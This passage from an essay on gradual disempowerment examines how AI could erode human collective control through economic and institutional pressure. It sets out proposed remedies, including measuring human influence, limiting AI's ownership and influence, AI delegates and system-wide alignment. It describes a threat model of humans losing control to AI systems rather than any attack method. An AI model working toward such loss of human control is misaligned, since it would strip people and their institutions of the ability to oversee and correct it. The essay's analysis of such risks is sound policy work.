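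Pessimists still have to answer the objection by explaining what AI adds to older trends. Some of them think gradual disempowerment continues a trend in which information technology already helps turn money into influence. If so, familiar remedies such as antitrust law and limits on campaign spending might solve much of the problem. Duvenaud puts more emphasis on the point when people become redundant. Those remedies might fail then, because they rely on governments that still have reasons to care what voters think.

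### What the proposed remedies would supply

Kulveit and colleagues sort their own proposals into four groups. Each would supply a different part of collective control:

| Proposal | What it would supply | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Measure human influence | A way to notice a bad course | Someone able to respond |
| Limit AI's influence | Time, and people who can still take over | A decision to set limits, and enforcement |
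| Strengthen human influence | Better ways to decide and act | Protection from competitors who skip them |
| Align the whole system | Knowledge of which parts are missing | Nearly everything else |

Measurement is the most modest of these proposals. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect small losses of control until they have already ceded authority. It lists the priorities that Kulveit and colleagues set: distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, finding the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and measuring which remedies work. It also calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and suggests long-term studies that follow the same institutions.

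A single score for human influence could mislead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence), but acknowledges that this leaves open how people share that influence. A town could score 0.5 because everyone had some say or because half its people had all of it. Counting the people involved in decisions wouldn't be enough either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use language models in practice, expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams could win business while producing work that doesn't reflect human values, even with people involved in every decision.

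Limits on AI's influence include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets and taxing the revenue it generates. These limits would keep people in practice and preserve some of their influence, so that a later decision to change course could still work. Kulveit and colleagues regard them as stopgaps. As AI improves, a hospital that has to employ human schedulers gives up more of the benefits of using AI, and the pressure to drop the rule increases. Like Krier's bargaining proposal, such limits presuppose some collective control, so they would work better within a well-governed country than between rival states.

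Proposals for strengthening human influence come closest to supplying what is missing. They include faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that advocate for people. Kulveit and Greenblatt both recommend such delegates and disagree only about how much they would achieve. Delegates could help a city council decide in time by telling it within hours what residents wanted. But *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that such repairs are unlikely to work by themselves, because an institution under pressure to act quickly will treat any human review as waste. One answer is to require review by law, so that a budget has no force until elected members have debated it. This would prevent the council from skipping review to save time, but a neighboring city could still attract its employers by deciding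 faster.

Researchers in system-wide alignment would study how to keep a whole society of people, institutions and AIs serving human interests. This is mainly a research program for now, but the council could at least use it to find out whether its money would do more good in measurement, training or courts.

Between countries, the penalty, F, is the hardest part to supply. The outside evaluators and audit laws that companies and governments have begun to adopt can raise the chance of catching a cheat, and AI delegates can draft the terms. But a powerful state that breaks an agreement about AI will still face only the penalties that other states are willing and able to impose. Those penalties may be very small if the other states depend on its models to run their hospitals.
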